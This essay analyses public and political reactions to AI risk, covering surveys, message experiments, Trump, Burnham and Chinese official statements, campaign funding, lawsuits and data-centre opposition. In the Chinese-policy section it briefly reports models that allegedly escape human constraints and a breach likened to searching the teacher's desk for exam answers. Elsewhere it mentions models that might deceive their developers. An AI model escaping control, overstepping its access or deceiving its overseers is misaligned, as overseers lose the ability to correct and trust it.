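Messages about extinction did worse than those about children or weapons of mass destruction. Lack of personal experience is a more convincing explanation than avoidance of thoughts of death, since parents can easily imagine losing a child but have nothing to compare with an AI takeover. Avoidance does not fit the results well because the more successful messages also evoked death. Focus groups repeatedly linked the subject of children to teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

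An example illustrates the argument about exponential growth. Suppose the longest task an AI system can complete doubles every six months, from one hour to two and then to four. After five years, or ten doublings, it would reach 1,024 hours. Someone who saw only the first doubling and expected another hour every six months would predict 11 hours.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the public and experts gave similar forecasts of the tasks AI would manage by the end of 2026, but the public expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks seven years later than the experts did. People who extend a curve as a straight line would make this kind of error, since their forecasts would differ little from the experts' at first and a great deal later. But the public may also have expected technical obstacles or new laws to slow AI down, and the panel's experts have underestimated progress too.

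### A Harvard audience before and after a warning

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the danger of advanced AI. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then discussed it with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

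Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, which makes the change look larger than it was. Fifty-four people chose the same range both times, 29 chose a higher one the second time, and six chose a lower one.

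People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Higher estimate | Lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' larger shift can't be explained by their having more room to change. The fall among the experts came entirely from two people and could easily be chance. The general pattern matches the conversation experiments on nuclear energy and food additives, in which people who knew more beforehand changed their opinions less.

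The event amplified perceived risk in this audience, but the audience was self-selected and unusually worried to begin with. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if they left because the talk had not convinced them, the published rise is too large. Some who stayed may have felt they ought to give a higher figure, although the survey was anonymous. Both surveys asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised the estimates more than it affected the change between them. There was no comparison group, and no later survey to show whether the effect lasted even a week.

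### Very worried, but not expecting a disaster

Worry about AI is much more common than the belief that it will end in disaster. If 73 percent of Americans are concerned about a threat to human survival and 27 percent think extinction likely, at least 46 percent are concerned about an outcome they do not think likely. The two figures come from polls of different people, so this estimate assumes that the registered voters in the second poll resemble adults in general.

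Worry reasonably depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A mother who thinks there is a 3 percent chance that AI will kill her children therefore has good reason to be very worried.

Her worry about human survival may also come partly from a general unease that includes her job and her children's friendships. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns, from job losses to plagiarism, and found a single dominant factor, meaning that people who worried about one tended to worry about the others. Despite this unease, she will probably give a low figure for the chance of an incident that kills 50 people if she expects AI to improve slowly or finds the idea of a disaster too much like a film.

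Her estimate of the chance of extinction may not be low, though, because her general unease can influence it too. The public's median estimate in the 2023 survey was 15 percent.

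## Governments, campaign groups and the consequences of public concern

Politicians both respond to public worry about AI and influence it. In the autumn of 2026 their messages conflicted. President Trump said the dangers were exaggerated, the British prime minister Andy Burnham called for humans to keep control of AI, and the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal published a warning about human survival. Concern in the United States has shifted from mostly Republican to mostly Democratic, although majorities in both parties still favour regulation. So far, public concern has led to bills, lawsuits and disputes over data centres, but people have not stopped using AI.

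### Official messages in Washington, London and Beijing

Trump answered the company leaders' call for a slowdown the next day. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), he blamed unidentified "negative forces" for claims about things he said won't happen. His main argument was rivalry with China: "whoever wins AI, wins". House speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, saying China would overtake the United States. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, did not deny the danger, but told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models were scary enough and to stop pretending that they needed permission.

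Trump's message has been inconsistent. Later in September he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", according to *Trump on superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong (jacquesthibs, 2026). His treasury secretary added that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

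Burnham was much more alarmed. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four safeguards that he wants other countries to agree on when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
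- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the press release's summary, he is reported as saying that "it looks like we could be approaching" such a moment, but in the quotation below it he says more firmly that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point".

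Two days earlier, Burnham had questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks. He was partly passing on the companies' own warnings, so people who hear both him and Anthropic's chief executive may mistake their views for independent opinions. His other source was the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's advice that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. This claim is narrower than saying a catastrophe is near, and many sceptics could accept it.

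Burnham also linked his warning to a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before. He said its speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. If they find that the attackers did not use AI, he will have turned an ordinary cyberattack into a signal event about AI.

The Chinese warning appeared on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the party journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), Qingyuan (青原, 2026) writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals humans did not expect and might even threaten human survival. This takes up one sentence of a long essay, and much of the rest is about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and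 poor countries. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. However, some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

The essay recommends firm safety limits and human control, with room for industry to experiment, but does not ask anyone to slow down. The journal's website republished these recommendations as 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a Fair Global System of AI Governance Together"). In July, the same website had already published a commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), which describes OpenAI's Hugging Face breach as something humans had long feared and compares the models to a student who climbs out of an exam to search the teacher's desk for the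 answers. Zhong rejects giving up AI and blames America's market-led approach for the danger, arguing that it gives safety too little attention. American leaders, meanwhile, cite China as a reason not to slow down.

The AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe was 5 percent, so Trump's assurance that the feared events won't happen attenuates the risk. Burnham's and Qingyuan's statements are harder to classify because neither gave a probability. Saying that AI "could" escape control or threaten survival is as consistent with a 5 percent chance as with a 50 percent chance.

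### How American concern changed parties

The Pew Research Center's question about concern and excitement gives the best record of partisan opinion before and after Trump returned to office. The 2023 and 2025 figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), and the national totals come from Pew Research Center (2026).

| More concerned than excited about AI | 2023 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
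|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 46% | 51% | 56% |
| Republicans | 59% | 50% | 49% |
| All adults | 52% | 50% | 52% |

The national share of people mainly concerned about AI was the same in 2026 as in 2023 because Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. The share was 13 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2023, and seven points lower in 2026.

Trump's enthusiasm for AI may have reassured some Republicans, as Axios (2026) suggests, but the timing does not match closely. The Republican figure fell at some point between the summer of 2023 and June 2025, and Joe Biden was president for most of that time. Democratic concern had risen by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Trump was out of office.

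People may worry less about AI when their own party is in charge. If so, what Trump says about AI matters less than the fact that he is president. In March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36 percent of Democrats, who had more trust in the European Union. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this as a reversal of the earlier pattern.

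Ratings of AI companies give mixed evidence on whether Republicans adopt the administration's view of them. In the annual survey that Axios runs with the pollster Harris, Republicans rated OpenAI one point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The parties' ratings of Anthropic differed by only one point, even though the company had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans had adopted the administration's view, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did, but many of them may never have heard of the dispute.

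In two polls, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported regulating AI, with support 12 points higher among Democrats in each. Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 poll in which 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 76 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release (Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*). The first poll's researchers report that party made no significant difference after they adjusted for ideology, age, income and other characteristics. But ideology and party overlap so much that adjusting for one can hide the effect of the other.

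The agreement predates the current dispute. Support for regulating AI among American local officials rose from 56 percent in 2022 to 74 percent in 2023, and among the Republican officials it rose from 43 to 68 percent. AI was then too new for either party to have a settled position on it. Some Republican politicians still depart from the president's position. Politico's *Poll* (2026) describes how Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, promoted an AI "bill of rights" that later failed, and how the administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill.

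After Trump dismissed the warnings in September, about half of Republicans still told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. According to Fortune, 67 percent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI, which must limit his ability to reassure the country as a whole. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to prioritize economic growth and competition with China, which Trump and Johnson both stress. They may have taken these priorities from their leaders, or the leaders may be saying what their voters already think.

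Only an experiment could separate the two, for example by showing people the same statement with and without Trump's name on it. The Institute for Family Studies' survey *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* came close. It reports that voters agreed more with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. But the speakers made different points, so the result does not show whether voters were responding to the person or the argument.

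### Campaigns for and against regulation

Campaign groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation have received money from the AI industry. Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups that opposes strict state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Labelling the sides "industry" and "safety" therefore hides a split between AI companies.

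| | For stricter rules | Against stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20 million from Anthropic to one group | More than $100 million promised to one network |
| Typical message | AI threatens jobs, children and human control | State laws will slow innovation and help China |
| Closest test of the message | Warnings about jobs and children motivated people most, and warnings about extinction least | Good news about AI and the environment reduced support for regulation |

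The test in the left-hand column is by Trippenbach and colleagues, whose focus groups give a reason to doubt that the winning message would work in practice. Participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom saw the danger as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also used search data to check what people do, as opposed to what they say. Americans hardly ever searched for "AI extinction", even after the scientists' statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Searching shows curiosity rather than support, but those deaths evidently led people to look up regulation, which the extinction warnings had not done.

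*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,142 Americans read either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more willing to see the government subsidise the adoption of AI. An industry advertisement with the same theme might have similar effects, though voters who see it among attack advertisements will give it less attention than paid participants give to a message in an experiment.

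Campaigns against regulation also have an easier task. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when an issue has low salience, as AI does, officials and organised interests decide policy with little pressure from voters. Opponents of a new law can concentrate on a few legislators without changing public opinion, while supporters have to make voters care enough to punish legislators who refuse to pass it.

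### Laws, lawsuits and data centres

The number of bills is the most visible sign of a political response. The website AI Directory counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2026, many of them meant to protect consumers and children. Introducing a bill takes a legislator little effort, though, and the fate of the Florida proposal shows that even a governor's support may not be enough to pass one. Not every AI law is a secondary effect of public alarm, either. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out.

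The moratorium that came closest to passing in Congress was on state AI laws rather than on AI itself. A provision in a 2025 budget bill would have restricted those laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Government Technology's *Report Finds Bipartisan Agreement on Government AI Regulation* contrasts the provision with a University of Maryland survey in which both Republicans and Democrats supported government regulation. Senators had reasons to object besides public opinion, such as protecting their states' powers, but such a lopsided vote suggests that few of them expected to gain from defending the provision.

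Lawsuits are a secondary effect that creates new signals. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and their complaint put those conversations in the news. Fear of being sued may also make companies more careful. Sacks thought this fear was one of the companies' real motives for wanting a slowdown, since they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. But it can also make them more secretive, because anything they disclose may become evidence.

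Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, give opponents something they can see. People object to their use of electricity and water, and Fortune reports that the issue has become prominent in major American election races. Data Center Watch, a research project run by an AI security company, estimated in early 2025 that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of American projects. Such totals probably overstate the effect, because developers also delay or abandon projects when they cannot find money, power or tenants.

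It is also uncertain how far this opposition is about AI. A neighbour who worries about higher electricity bills would have the same complaint if the building stored films, so that opposition is hardly a secondary effect of AI risk. Others may oppose it because they fear for their jobs and a planning meeting is the only place where anyone asks for their opinion. Their opposition would be a secondary effect of AI risk.

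Street protests over AI have been modest compared with the campaigns against nuclear power. When the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety in 2026, a small group gathered outside with signs.

### Why people keep using AI

Avoidance is the secondary effect most clearly missing for AI. Sales of Vacherin Mont d'Or fell sharply after the Swiss scare, but the share of American adults who use a language model every week rose to 65 percent by May 2026. In an NBC News poll that AI Directory describes, 57 percent of voters said that AI's risks outweighed its benefits. If both figures hold for all American adults, at least 22 percent of them use a language model every week and also think AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

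People who worry about AI but keep using it need not be hypocrites or secretly unworried, because avoiding AI protects them only from harms that fall on the user, such as dependence or bad advice. Unlike someone who stops eating a contaminated cheese, someone who stops using ChatGPT is just as exposed as before to an AI-designed virus or an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers. She may also be more likely to lose her job to a colleague who uses it. Continued use is therefore weak evidence about how seriously people take the larger dangers.

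### Whether the response fits the risks

The experts in Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study rated AI with dangerous capabilities, its use for weapons or cyberattacks, and the concentration of power as the most severe risks. They did not dismiss environmental harm, but placed it outside their top five. Most of the local response concerns visible harms, such as a data centre's demand for power or a chatbot's influence on a teenager. National governments have paid more attention to the dangers the experts ranked highest. Burnham's proposals deal mainly with loss of control and misuse, and the incident-reporting laws in California and New York apply only to very large harms.

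The mismatch is due partly to public perception and partly to the limits on what courts and planning boards can decide. A court needs a plaintiff who has suffered harm, and a planning board can rule only on a building in its own district. Neither has a procedure for dealing with a model that might deceive its developers next year. Even people who share the experts' priorities may argue about water, because that is what the board is deciding. Blocking one building also does little to address the experts' main worries if the developer can build it in the next county.

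Local action can be justified even when experts consider other risks worse, because residents bear the cost of the building and may have a good case against it. The danger is that politicians will treat action on electricity prices as their answer to public concern about AI, and leave the control of powerful models to the companies that build them.

### The costs of responding too much or too little

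Those who fear an over-response worry mostly about what the world would lose by waiting. Johnson argues that a rushed law would let China win the AI race, which he calls "a threat to every single American". Zhong similarly complains that strict rules hold back innovation in Europe. The concern for poorer countries is that they would miss out on a share of the technology. Qingyuan cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87 percent of large AI models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. Burnham, who wants tighter control, also expects AI to improve healthcare and create good jobs.

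People who fear too weak a response point out that some mistakes cannot be corrected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns of biological attacks and of systems that humans can no longer control. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher quoted in Fortune, objects that the government is letting AI companies do whatever they want.

The two sides would have to settle how much a delay lowers the risk of human extinction, as a rough calculation shows. If a one-year delay postponed medical advances that would have prevented a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths, 6 million more people would die. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, which far exceeds those deaths. Lowering it by a hundredth of a point would save only 800,000. The lives saved and lost would be equal at a reduction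 of 0.075 of a point.

No survey of experts has measured how much a delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe, because a forecast of that chance does not include the effect of a delay. Johnson's argument implies that a delay might even increase the risk, if slowing American companies let less careful ones take the lead. Amodei's proposal for agreements between rival powers is meant to prevent that. People who assign the same probability to extinction can therefore disagree about whether to slow AI development.
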